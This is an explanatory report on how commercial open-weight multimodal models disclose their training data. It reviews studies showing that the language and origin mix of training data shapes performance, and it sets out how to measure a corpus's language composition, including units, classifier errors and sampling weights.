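# Training-Data and Language Disclosure in Commercial Open-Weight Multimodal Models

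## What open-weight multimodal models are trained on, and who needs to know

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its developer also releases the training data or code. A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of content, such as text and images. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and other companies publish open-weight multimodal models, but they usually disclose much less about the text, pictures and recordings used to train them. They mostly omit data composition, meaning the shares of a training corpus that come from each source, subject, language and modality (kind of content).

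### Weights, openness and the word "commercial"

A neural network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has roughly 27 billion of them. Training sets their values. A program gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After the program has gone through the whole corpus, the developer saves the weights in a file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model privately, study it or train it further. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and customers can use it only through the owner's service.

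A model's weights file does not list its training data, so a buyer cannot open it and count how much Bengali the corpus contained. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications on language models, points out that the parameters do not link back to the training data by default.

A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code, and either its data or enough information to rebuild the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released all three. Mozilla also checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

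Companies and newspapers often call any downloadable model "open source", which blurs the difference between openness and transparency. To avoid this confusion, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) calls a model open if its weights are public, and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. By these definitions, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba publish open models but are quite opaque.

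"Commercial" also has two senses. A release can be commercial because a company made it or because its licence lets businesses use it. Usually both are true, but a university may license its model to businesses, and a company may restrict its own model to research.

### How widely people use these models

Hugging Face is the main site for sharing AI models, and its *Models* catalogue listed 3,192,960 entries in October 2026. Several of the most popular general-purpose releases, including Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, are labelled there as models that take images and text and return text. Questions about a leading open-weight model's training data therefore now often concern images as well as text.

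The largest family is Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads in six months, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* compares that claim with Hugging Face's own count of about 2.045 billion for the first seven months of 2026, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Much of the gap between the two Qwen figures arises because Alibaba added up downloads from several platforms, presumably including China's ModelScope, while Hugging Face counted only its own. By Hugging Face's August count, developers had built another 151,448 models on Qwen.

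Download figures overstate how much people use models, because software also downloads them automatically. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, cite vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests download a small old Meta model that hardly anyone uses. They counted at most one download per user per day, excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, and found 2.2 billion downloads for all remaining models on Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Two billion in seven months for one family is close to that total, so it probably includes many automated downloads. Downloads are also very concentrated. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's summer report, says 1.5% of model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Hugging Face had 2.96 million repositories at the time, so 1.5% is still about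 44,000, and they come from many developers. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads from developers outside the top twenty grew from about 20% to more than half by 2025, even when they credited each download of an adapted model to the maker of its base model.

Measures that don't rely on downloads point the same way. In a 2026 developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of respondents used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, eight of the ten busiest models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese developers built seven of those eight. These counts cover only traffic through OpenRouter, so they exclude models that companies run on their own machines.

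### The stages of training and the data that enters at each

A model that takes images or speech as input typically goes through text pre-training, encoder training, joint training and post-training, though the order varies by developer.

In text pre-training, a program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Most of the data is crawled web text, supplemented with books, scientific papers, encyclopedias and program code. FineWeb, a public web corpus that Hohensinner and colleagues cite, contains 15 trillion tokens, or 44 terabytes. Nobody can read that much text, so developers use software to remove duplicates, spam and pages that a quality classifier scores badly. This filtering can substantially change the mix of languages. For example, a classifier that learned to judge quality from English reference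 works may discard good pages in Yoruba. Developers also include scanned books and PDF files, which character-recognition software first converts to text. If the software reads a script poorly, the resulting text is garbled or missing.

The language model cannot use a photograph directly, so a separate network, the vision encoder, converts it into vectors (lists of numbers) that represent its content. Developers commonly train the encoder on images paired with their alt text, the short descriptions that web authors attach to pictures for blind readers and search engines. In the widely used contrastive method, a program compares every image in a batch with every caption and adjusts the weights so that true pairs score high and all other combinations score low. In a batch of 1,000 pairs, each image has one right caption and 999 wrong ones. If the corpus shows a wedding garment only under the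 caption "traditional dress", the encoder gets little practice in distinguishing it from other garments with the same caption.

Many developers use an existing encoder instead of training their own, so their models also depend on the data its maker used. One version of CLIP, a contrastive encoder from OpenAI, accounts for 2.1% of the all-time downloads in Longpre and colleagues' ranking. OpenAI published CLIP's weights but not the image-text pairs it was trained on, so a company that builds on CLIP cannot fully describe its own model's training data.

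Audio encoders do the same for sound. They are trained on recorded speech from audiobooks, broadcasts, podcasts and online video soundtracks, some of it transcribed. Hours are the natural unit for measuring this speech, and its accents and recording conditions matter as well as its language.

Joint training connects the encoder to the language model. A small network called a projector converts the encoder's vectors into a form that the language model can process alongside tokens, and the combined model continues to predict text, now with images or sound in its input. Some of the data is paired, such as an image with its caption, a page scan with its text, or a clip with its transcript. Some is interleaved, meaning documents such as web pages and textbooks in which images keep their original places between the paragraphs. Interleaved data gives the model practice with several images in one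 context and with text that discusses an image without describing it. Video usually enters as a sequence of still frames, with subtitles or a transcript if there is one. Some developers mix images and audio into pre-training from the beginning, which merges the stages but uses the same kinds of data.

A growing part of this material is synthetic data, which another AI model generated. Alt text is often short or wrong, so developers have a captioning model write longer descriptions. A photo of a market in Lagos may then be described only in machine-written English. Counting the images in such a corpus by origin would give quite a different impression from counting the captions by language. Hohensinner and colleagues list further risks of training on model output: biases and proprietary material can pass from the older model to the newer one, and the older model's own sources may also be unknown.

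Post-training turns the pre-trained model into an assistant. Developers train the model first on example requests with good answers, many of them about an image or a recording, and then on judgments of which of two answers is better. Human annotators write and rate some of this material, and other models produce much of the rest. There is far less of this data than pre-training data, but it strongly affects how the model behaves, including which language it replies in and which norms of politeness it follows. Relevant facts about this stage include the annotators' countries, their languages, and the instructions they received.

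Developers train models that produce images or video mainly on captioned pictures and clips. These models use a text encoder, which may again come from someone else, to interpret the user's request. Captions matter even more here because the model learns from them how to match its output to the words of a request.

### Four things a developer can disclose

At any of these stages, a developer can disclose the data's sources, their proportions, the processing method, and the data itself. *How to assess openness of training data*, Blankvoort's guide for an index of open AI models, makes nearly the same division and matches each level to a main use. A list of sources is mostly useful for assessing rights, the exact mixture for theoretical evaluation, the filtering method for replication, and the full dataset for open-source development.

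| What the developer publishes | What a reader can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Which sites, archives and datasets went in | How much each one contributed |
| Proportions (the data composition) | How much of the corpus is Hindi, or code, or captioned images | Which pages, pictures and recordings make up each share |
| Processing methods | What the filters removed, which captions a machine wrote | How much of each language survived, unless the developer also gives counts |
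| The data itself | Almost any property that a reader has the means to measure | How often training repeated each part, and whether contributors agreed |

Two developers could publish identical lists of training sources and still train on very different amounts of Hindi. Suppose both list the same web crawl, encyclopedias and caption dataset, and each trains on 10 trillion tokens. If Hindi makes up 5% of one developer's tokens and 0.05% of the other's, the first model is trained on 500 billion tokens of Hindi and the second on 5 billion.

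Under Blankvoort's index, disclosure at any one of the four levels is satisfactory, so he warns that an "open-data" model may lack the detail a given reader needs. He also warns against taking a dataset's licence at face value, since many openly licensed datasets contain copyrighted material. He rates pre-training and fine-tuning data separately because developers often publish their fine-tuning data but keep their pre-training data proprietary.

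Blankvoort argues that if a company fine-tunes a model that another company had already fine-tuned, real openness requires disclosing the datasets from every step. 华尔街见闻 reported that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, some of them fine-tuned and others only compressed or converted for particular hardware. An American company that adapts a Chinese model can document its own additions thoroughly without disclosing anything about most of the training data.

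### Who needs the information, and for what decision

A company in Nairobi might want an assistant that reads photographed forms and answers questions about them in Swahili. It has to choose a base model, decide how much Swahili data to collect for further training, and work out what to test most thoroughly. For these decisions, it needs to know the share of Swahili at each training stage, not just that the model "supports" Swahili, because the model may have been trained on plenty of Swahili web text but almost no images of Swahili documents. A company deploying in Hindi has the same problem, with an additional script to handle. Such companies are now ordinary customers. Rai reports that Alibaba distributes Qwen through its cloud platform to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa.

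Rights holders, such as photographers and newspaper publishers, want to know whether a developer used particular works so they can decide whether to seek a licence, block crawlers or go to court. Percentages by language don't help them, and a list naming only "publicly available web data" helps little. A publisher needs domains and dataset names, but even a domain may be too broad for a photographer, because copies of one picture appear on many sites.

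Regulators need statements they can check and compare across companies to decide whether a company has met its duties. The main legal instrument for this is the public summary of training data that the European Union requires providers of general-purpose models to publish.

Researchers can measure bias in a model's outputs without any disclosure, but explaining it is harder. If a model describes doctors as men, the cause may lie in the corpus, the filtering or the training procedure, and each calls for a different repair. Hohensinner and colleagues argue that information on the data's origins lets researchers distinguish bias in the sources from bias introduced by the architecture or training, and trace it to specific parts of the data. The need for this information is growing as scientists use these models more. At the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, papers that used only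 open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed models three to one, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn figures. Yet Longpre and colleagues found that downloads have been shifting away from models with disclosed training data.

Speaker communities have a different stake because they may be the source of the data as well as its intended users. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Such a community has to decide whether to share recordings with an outside developer, and on what terms. It also has reason to ask whether a company has already copied its broadcasts from the web. To find out, it would need to know which archives the company's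 Māori speech came from, who recorded it and under what permission, not just the total hours.

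## How the languages and cultures in the data change what a model can do

Figures on the languages and origins of training data help a buyer or researcher only if they relate to what the model can do. Researchers have tested whether they do by training several models the same way on different data. The effects are often large, but a language's share of the data does not predict them well on its own.

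### English-only and worldwide images

Many developers keep only images with English captions when they train a vision encoder. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this filtering by training versions of SigLIP, a contrastive encoder similar to CLIP, on parts of WebLI, Google's private collection of web images and text. The first version used only pairs with English captions. The second used pairs from the whole web in their original languages, and the third used the same worldwide images with captions machine-translated into English. The researchers trained every version on 10 billion pairs and repeated each run three times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

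| Test | English captions only | Worldwide, original captions | Worldwide, translated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Guessing the country of a photo (GeoDE) | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |
| Everyday objects, mostly Western photos (ImageNet) | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Finding the caption for a photo (COCO) | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

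The English-only encoder mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada. Its average loss on household objects was small, but Dollar Street also records each household's monthly income, and the encoder recognised only 29.9% of objects from homes with less than $200 a month, compared with 62.4% from the richest group. Worldwide data with translated captions narrowed that gap from 32.5 points to 27.4. On a test whose pictures and concepts native speakers had chosen, the same data raised accuracy for Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin but hardly changed it for Swahili and Tamil.

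The two worldwide versions differ only in the language of their captions, so comparing them separates the effect of language from that of the images' origin. Translation helped with landmarks, probably because that test used English names. The country-guessing test used no captions, and both worldwide versions beat the English-only one on it by more than 13 points. A developer that disclosed only its caption languages would therefore leave out where its images came from, which also matters.

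Quality filters can have a similar effect to language filters. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to select 5 billion English pairs whose text closely matched the image. They found that this kind of selection disproportionately removed culturally specific content, even when the starting pool held 100 billion pairs. For text, Khan, Faraz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chitrakshara*, a dataset paper on eleven Indian languages, that filters built on English-trained models remove too much Indian-language content, but they did not measure the loss experimentally. Any such loss would matter for Hindi, which by their figures makes up only about 0.2% of Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training corpora.

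Wang and colleagues also compared a collection of 100 billion pairs with a random tenth of it, which had practically the same mix of languages. They trained one encoder once through the full collection and another ten times through the smaller one, so both processed the same number of examples. The encoder trained on the full collection guessed the country in Dollar Street photos correctly 41.7% of the time, against 35.9% for the other. The two did not differ significantly on the usual Western tests. A table of language percentages would look almost the same for both collections, so a reader also needs the number of distinct examples.

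Repeating data from rare languages can help too. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues raised the shares of seven languages, including Swahili, Māori and Telugu, from between 0.001% and 0.267% of the data to 1% each. They did this by changing the sampling weight, which is how often training shows part of the corpus relative to its size. For a language that started at 0.001%, each pair then appeared about a thousand times as often. Results improved for the rare languages and on cultural tests, with little loss in the common languages.

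All these results concern encoders, and the differences may not carry over to a finished assistant. Wang and colleagues built their encoders into PaliGemma, a Google model that answers questions about images, and fine-tuned it. The average score was 73.6 with encoders trained on 1 billion distinct pairs and 73.9 with those trained on 100 billion. Those tests covered reading text, multilingual tasks and general image content, but left out the cultural tests on which the encoders had differed most.

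### Languages lost and recovered in later training

A model that handles a language well in text may still not answer in it when the request includes a picture. In *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization*, Pikabea, Lacunza and colleagues (2025) started from Salamandra, a language model trained on 35 European languages, and trained it to handle images using only English image data. When they asked for captions in other languages, the model answered German requests in German only 2.7% of the time, Spanish requests in Spanish 4.4% of the time and French requests in French 12.2% of the time. Nearly all the other answers were in English.

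The researchers fixed the problem without foreign-language captions by mixing in 315,496 text-only examples, roughly one for every twenty image examples, over the last three of four training stages. The share of German requests answered in German rose to 88.7%, and the shares for Spanish and Dutch both passed 90%. When the researchers added the same text only in the final stage, the German share reached 24.5%. Performance on English image tests changed little, with a gain of 1.4 points on diagrams and a loss of 2.7 on everyday scenes.

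Adding more text did not reliably make the model answer in Russian. Pikabea and colleagues doubled the amount of text three times, from about 1% to 10% of the image data, and the share of Russian requests answered in Russian went from 91.5% to 81.9%, then 52.9%, then 93.3%. They trained only one model at each setting, so some of this variation may be chance. Even so, it would have been hard to predict the result knowing only that Salamandra had learned Russian, or only how much text the later stages contained.

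In *TowerVision*, Viveiros, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) changed one part of a multilingual image model at a time, in versions with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They measured the results in 23 languages on ALM-Bench, a set of questions about images from many cultures.

They first varied the text backbone, the language model to which the encoder is attached. Replacing Gemma 2 with Tower+, a version of it with further multilingual training, raised the multilingual score from 75.1 to 81.1 for the small model and from 81.5 to 85.2 for the large one. But the small model's score for reading English text in images fell from 63.0 to 58.6.

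The encoder mattered mainly when the fine-tuning data was all in English. With that data, the small model scored 60.2 with the original SigLIP and 67.1 with SigLIP2, whose training data was more multilingual. After multilingual fine-tuning, the scores were 80.7 and 81.1, so the better encoder hardly helped. The language of the data can't explain all of the improvement from multilingual fine-tuning, because the multilingual set also contained many questions about culture. With SigLIP2, the small model's English score also rose, from 69.3 to 77.1.

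Viveiros and colleagues found no benefit from adding multilingual data at one stage of training. They trained the projector between the encoder and the language model on about 702,000 English captions. When they added about 368,000 translated captions, the multilingual score fell slightly at both model sizes. The same captions might have been useful later in training. A developer that reports one language table for the whole process therefore omits the stage at which each language was used, which readers need to know to interpret the table.

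### Transfer between languages

Training in one language often improves a model in another, because the network stores part of what it learns in a form that several languages share. This makes a language's share of the training data a weaker guide to the model's performance in that language. Viveiros and colleagues trained one model on ten widely used languages and dialects and another on twenty, keeping the size of the dataset the same. The second model did better in the original ten, even though they made up less of its data, and in some languages outside both sets. The gains were larger for the 2-billion-parameter model.

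Multilingual training can also improve performance in English. Baiamonte, Fano and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models*, compared English-only training with a mix of 40% English and 15% each of French, German, Italian and Spanish, using three language models. On MMBench, a general image quiz, the average score across the four other languages rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The largest model, LLaMA3-8B, also gained 5.4 points on English questions about diagrams, while the other two changed by half a point or less. One of the models did worse on another test in the four languages. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of language, because the English-only baseline used the original captions and answers, while an AI model had rewritten the multilingual set.

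Studies of encoders mostly point the same way. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) reports that translated captions from non-English pages improved performance on most vision tasks, including English-centred ones. In *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025), a multilingual encoder that had seen much less English rivalled an English-only one at scoring English captions. But Pouget and colleagues found that worldwide data lowered scores on ImageNet and COCO. Whether a developer has to trade one kind of performance for another evidently depends on other training choices.

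Transfer can also fail between closely related languages. When Pikabea and colleagues repeated their repair without any German text, the model answered only 5.4% of German requests in German, although the text still included the related languages Dutch and English. In a video experiment, Viveiros and colleagues replaced half of the English training conversations with translations into the model's other languages. Accuracy rose from 27.8% to 37.2% in Hindi but fell from 19.7% to 18.7% in Urdu, which was not among the training languages. Urdu is very close to spoken Hindi but uses a different script. A buyer who needs Urdu therefore can't rely on good Hindi results and has reason to ask whether the developer included Urdu.

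### How current models perform by language

Recent open-weight models still perform unevenly, even in languages with plenty of data. Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues tested 45 of them, including models from the Qwen, GLM, InternVL and Gemma families, on document pages in five languages (*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The thirteen tasks ranged from copying out a page to answering questions about its tables. The models averaged 55.7 out of 100 in English, 53.8 in Spanish, 53.3 in Italian, 52.5 in French and 50.6 in German. Of the 45 models, 34 scored highest in English and 42 scored lowest in German.

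Larger models scored higher in all five languages, but the gap between a model's best and worst language persisted. It averaged 5.7 points for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 4.8 for those with 10 to 40 billion, and 5.2 for those with more. Law made up 35.9% of the Italian examples and 4.9% of the English ones, but adjusting for such differences in subject barely changed the results.

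Comparisons between model families are less reliable because a Qwen model wrote most of the reference answers. Qwen3.6-27B had the highest overall average at 69.0, followed by the best Gemma model at 65.4, InternVL at 62.1 and GLM at 59.2. Among models of equal size, Gabburo and colleagues found that Qwen led by an average of 8.7 points on tasks scored by similarity to the reference answers, but by only 2.7 on two tasks scored in other ways. Comparing a model's German results with its own English results largely avoids this problem.

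The five languages all use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of text available, so these gaps are little guide to results in Swahili or Hindi. When Viveiros and colleagues tested the older Qwen2.5-VL on ALM-Bench, the 3-billion-parameter version scored 81.0 in English and 76.2 on average across the languages, while the 7-billion version scored about the same in English as on average. An average over 23 languages can hide poor results in a few of them. *VLURes* (Atuhurra, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on articles and pictures from websites in English, Japanese, Swahili and Urdu. The best, OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, scored 6.7 points below human performance overall, and the open models scored lower still. Those models are now old, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

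### Public datasets have grown without becoming more balanced

These gaps might shrink by themselves if the public data available to developers became more balanced. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, checked whether public data was becoming more balanced by tracing the origins of nearly 4,000 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024. The datasets covered 608 languages and had creators in 67 countries (Longpre, Singh et al., 2024, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*).

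The number of languages and countries grew steadily. The researchers measured how evenly the data was spread with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country or language has an equal amount and approaches 1 when a single one has nearly everything. For the countries of dataset creators, it was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video, with no significant change since 2013. Language concentration did not fall significantly either, except among language families in text. A few large multilingual projects added many languages, but most new datasets still had only one.

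In an audit of public datasets, those created by organisations in North America and Europe held 93% of the text, 61% of the speech and 60% of the video. Those from Africa and South America held less than 0.2% of each. The audit classified each dataset by the headquarters of the organisation that released it, so Kenyan radio recordings published by an American university would count as American. The figures are therefore better evidence of who builds public datasets than of whose speech and surroundings the datasets contain. The text figures cover only post-training data, and the audit excluded image datasets and companies' private collections.

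A reader may also learn little about a dataset's contents from its name. About 70% of the speech and video in the audit came from YouTube, which has uploaders almost everywhere. Licences were a poor guide to restrictions on commercial use. Only 21% to 33% of the content, depending on the modality, carried a non-commercial licence, but at least 78% came from a source that restricted commercial use.

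### Whether testing could replace disclosure

A buyer with a single language and a well-defined task can largely do without this information. The company in Nairobi that wants an assistant to read Swahili forms can photograph a few hundred of them, run several models and choose the most accurate. It would learn more about its own task this way than from any table of training languages, especially since transfer from other languages may make a model trained on little Swahili more accurate than one trained on more.

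Testing is a weaker substitute for disclosure when the buyer serves many languages or doesn't know which tests to run. Someone who compared the encoders of Pouget and colleagues on ImageNet and COCO alone would have chosen the one trained only on English captions and missed its failures on landmarks and poorer homes. Even a multilingual test might not have helped. Crossmodal-3600 has captions in 36 languages, but the three encoders did not differ significantly on its English or translated captions. Pouget and colleagues examined its pictures and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of those from non-Western countries. Knowing that one encoder had seen only English captions would have given a tester a reason to look for a more suitable test.

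Many places and languages have no such test. Dollar Street is unusually diverse, but it covers only 63 countries, some with just one or two households (*Bridging the Digital Divide*, 2023). All 45 of its Canadian images came from one home. Before Atuhurra and colleagues built their benchmark, image-text collections in Swahili and Urdu had at most 100 images or only one-sentence captions. A developer that releases a model in dozens of languages will have tested it thoroughly in some and hardly at all in others.

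A model's results in tested languages don't reliably predict its results in others. The repair by Pikabea and colleagues worked for Spanish, French and Dutch but not for German, which was missing from the added text. With a list of the languages in that text, a tester could have suspected the problem before running a test.

Testing is also a poor way to find the cause of a failure. When the Barcelona model answered German requests in English, an outsider might have concluded that it needed more German in pre-training, which is expensive. The researchers knew that the language model had already learned German, so they looked at the later stages and found a much cheaper solution. The German gap in document reading is still unexplained. German is one of the most common languages on the web, so a simple shortage of text seems unlikely. The cause could be too few German document scans, a filter,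 the way the models split long German words, or the scoring itself. Outsiders can't easily tell which without knowing what the developers used.

Test scores are hard to trust if the test images were in the training data. Before training their encoders, Wang and colleagues removed images that matched those in more than 90 common tests. They could do this because they had the whole collection. A buyer who downloads only the weights can't repeat that check, and needs the developer to say whether it did the check and for which tests.

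## How to measure the language and cultural make-up of a multimodal corpus

To report that a corpus is 15% Hindi, a developer has to choose a unit of measurement, identify the language of each item, and account for how often training repeats it. For a multimodal model, the developer also does the same for images, speech and video, and estimates where the content came from. These choices can greatly change the percentage.

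### Choosing a unit

Suppose a text corpus contains 60 million English documents that average 600 tokens, 30 million Chinese documents that average 500, and 10 million Hindi documents that average 900. During training, the model goes through the Hindi text three times and the rest once.

| Language | Share of documents | Tokens in the corpus | Share of tokens | Tokens seen in training | Share of tokens seen |
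|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60% | 36 billion | 60% | 36 billion | 46.2% |
| Chinese | 30% | 15 billion | 25% | 15 billion | 19.2% |
| Hindi | 10% | 9 billion | 15% | 27 billion | 34.6% |

All three percentages for Hindi are correct, so readers need to know the unit to interpret a share. So does anyone applying the language indicator of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 yes-or-no disclosure indicators.

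Documents are the easiest unit to count, since crawlers and filters already handle the web one page at a time. They suit questions about sources, such as how many pages came from Indian newspapers. But a document can be a paragraph or a book, and its length depends partly on how the developer extracts and filters pages. *mOSCAR* (Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues, 2025) describes a web corpus of 303 million documents with text and images in 163 languages. Khan and colleagues count an average of 212 tokens per Hindi document in that corpus, against 587 in their own, which comes from the same web archive.

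Bytes, the unit of file size, don't depend on any model, but scripts need different amounts of storage. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and a character in any other script takes at least two. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, compared translations of the same text and calculated each language's "byte premium", the number of bytes it needs for every byte of English. Burmese has a premium of 5.10 and Georgian one of 4.34, so a gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English. A developer can correct for this by dividing each language's bytes by its premium, as *Goldfish* (2024) did for a set of single-language models covering 350 languages. The correction needs little translated text, because 100 lines give nearly the same premiums as a large collection. It may also make language shares more useful for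 predicting performance, but the improvement Arnett and colleagues found was small and not statistically significant.

Word counts are easier for most readers to picture, and *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes them as common practice for highly multilingual datasets. But Chinese, Japanese and Thai have no spaces between words, so the count depends on the software that splits the text. For *FineWeb2*, a web corpus in more than 1,000 languages, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) collected splitters for many languages and, where a language had none, used the one for its closest relative. Word counts are also hard to compare between languages that do use spaces, because one Turkish word may express what takes several words in English.

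Tokens measure what the model processes, and developers plan their training budgets in them. The count depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites earlier work in which the number of tokens needed for the same content varied by a factor of 2 to 15 between languages. Changing the tokenizer can therefore change a language's share. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes adapting an existing tokenizer to Indian languages, which cut the average Hindi word from 2.05 tokens to 1.66 and the average Gujarati word from 3.61 to 1.91. If the Hindi text in the example took 19% fewer tokens, as it would with the same reduction, and the other languages' counts stayed the same, Hindi's share would fall from 15% to 12.5% with no change to the text.

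For most disclosures, tokens are the best main unit as long as the developer names the tokenizer. Document and byte counts take almost no work to add, and they help readers compare companies that use different tokenizers.

### Identifying the language

Most web pages have no language label, so developers run a classifier over the text. The usual kind compares short sequences of letters with those typical of each language, then returns a language and a confidence score. Larger neural classifiers can be more accurate, but Penedo and colleagues judged them too slow and expensive for a whole web crawl.

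The developer can label whole documents or single lines. A whole document gives the classifier more evidence, but a page with a Hindi article surrounded by English menus then gets only one language label. Labelling by line handles mixed pages better. This may explain why OSCAR, a public corpus labelled by line, had less text in the wrong language than a similar corpus labelled by document, according to *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021).

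The developer also has to set a minimum confidence score for the classifier's language labels. Penedo and colleagues trained small models on text that passed different thresholds. The models performed best with thresholds above 0.8 for Arabic and Russian, but around 0.3 for Swahili. Even that threshold removed almost 65% of the documents labelled Swahili, so a count taken before filtering would show nearly three times as many Swahili documents as one taken after.

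Some texts have no single right language label. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to label web text in 109 languages and varieties. When volunteers gave a line two different labels, both were kinds of Arabic more than half the time. A developer should therefore publish its list of labels and explain whether, for example, Egyptian Arabic has its own. It should also count scripts separately, because people often write Hindi and Urdu in Latin letters and classifiers identify such text poorly. In one dataset that Kreutzer and colleagues checked, the whole sample of Urdu in its usual script was correct, but only 0.5% of the Latin-script sample was.

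### Why counts of rare languages go wrong

Even an accurate classifier can badly miscount a rare language. Suppose that 1,000 of one million documents are in such a language. With 95% recall, the classifier correctly labels 950 of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.2%, it also wrongly labels 1,998 of the other 999,000 documents as being in that language. The developer counts 2,948 documents, almost three times the true number, and only 32% of them are in the language.

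The same classifier does well on a common language. If 100,000 of the million documents were in Hindi, it would correctly label 95,000 of them and mislabel 1,800 documents in other languages as Hindi. Its count would be only 3% too low, and 98% of the documents it labelled Hindi would be in Hindi.

Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, give the general formula. Precision is the proportion of labelled documents that are correct, x is the language's true share of the corpus, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate:

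precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

If a language has 10,000 pages on a web of 100 billion, even a language-identification classifier with 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce a corpus with less than 0.1% of its text in that language.

The 0.2% false-positive rate in the example is realistic. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues compared seven classifiers on the 76 languages they all covered and found average rates between 0.1% and 1.4%. They also found that tests on clean text overstate the classifiers' performance. GlotLID, which Penedo and colleagues used, scored 96.5 out of 100 on professionally translated sentences but only 68.6 on web text, although the two tests covered different languages.

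Kreutzer and colleagues found many such errors in published corpora. They had 51 volunteers check samples of up to 100 lines from 205 language-specific corpora in five public datasets. Fifteen of the samples contained no correct sentences, and in 87 less than half of the text was usable. Three of the datasets pair sentences with translations, so bad translations account for many of these failures. But the two datasets without translations had serious problems too. In one of them, the multilingual web corpus mC4, 16% of the average language sample was in the wrong language and another 11% was not language at all.

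When the researchers weighted languages by size, the share of mC4 in the wrong language fell from 16% to 2.3%, because the data for the largest languages was nearly perfect. An overall error rate therefore hides most of the problems in rare languages. Neither figure is an exact estimate for the whole dataset, because the volunteers mostly checked the smallest corpora.

Newer corpora also contain documents labelled with the wrong language. Before their final cleaning, Penedo and colleagues found that in roughly a third of 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of the language's distinctive words. They note that false positives can exceed 90% of the data for a rare language that is related to a common one. They then used word lists to remove many of these documents. A manual check found that this raised precision by almost 30% for some languages.

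Language classifiers make systematic errors. Much of the text labelled "Shona" in mC4 was Kinyarwanda. Kreutzer and colleagues give this as an example of a classifier assigning a language it did not support to a similar one. Half of the "Oromo" that Caswell and colleagues collected was English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because "essa" and "ess" are common letter sequences in Oromo. A developer can't find such errors by applying an average error rate.

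In principle, a developer that knows the classifier's error rates can recover the true share by subtracting f from the observed share and dividing the result by r − f. In the example, (0.2948% − 0.2%) / (95% − 0.2%) gives the true share of 0.1%. But if the developer wrongly believed the false-positive rate was 0.25%, the corrected count would be about 470 documents instead of 1,000.

Reading a random sample of the documents with that label is usually safer. If 32 out of 100 are correct, the developer can estimate that between about 680 and 1,210 of the 2,948 are correct, a range that includes the true figure of 950. This method doesn't measure how many documents the classifier missed. But sampling takes little work, and Kreutzer and colleagues found that people who don't speak a language can often spot serious problems by scanning 100 sentences.

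### Applying the sampling weights

Developers often repeat text in small languages and use only part of the text in large ones. To calculate each language's share of training, the developer multiplies its tokens by the number of passes through them, then divides by the total for all languages. In the three-language example, three passes through 9 billion Hindi tokens make 27 billion out of 78 billion, or 34.6%. Counting documents instead of tokens, with repeats still included, gives Hindi 30 million out of 120 million, or 25%.

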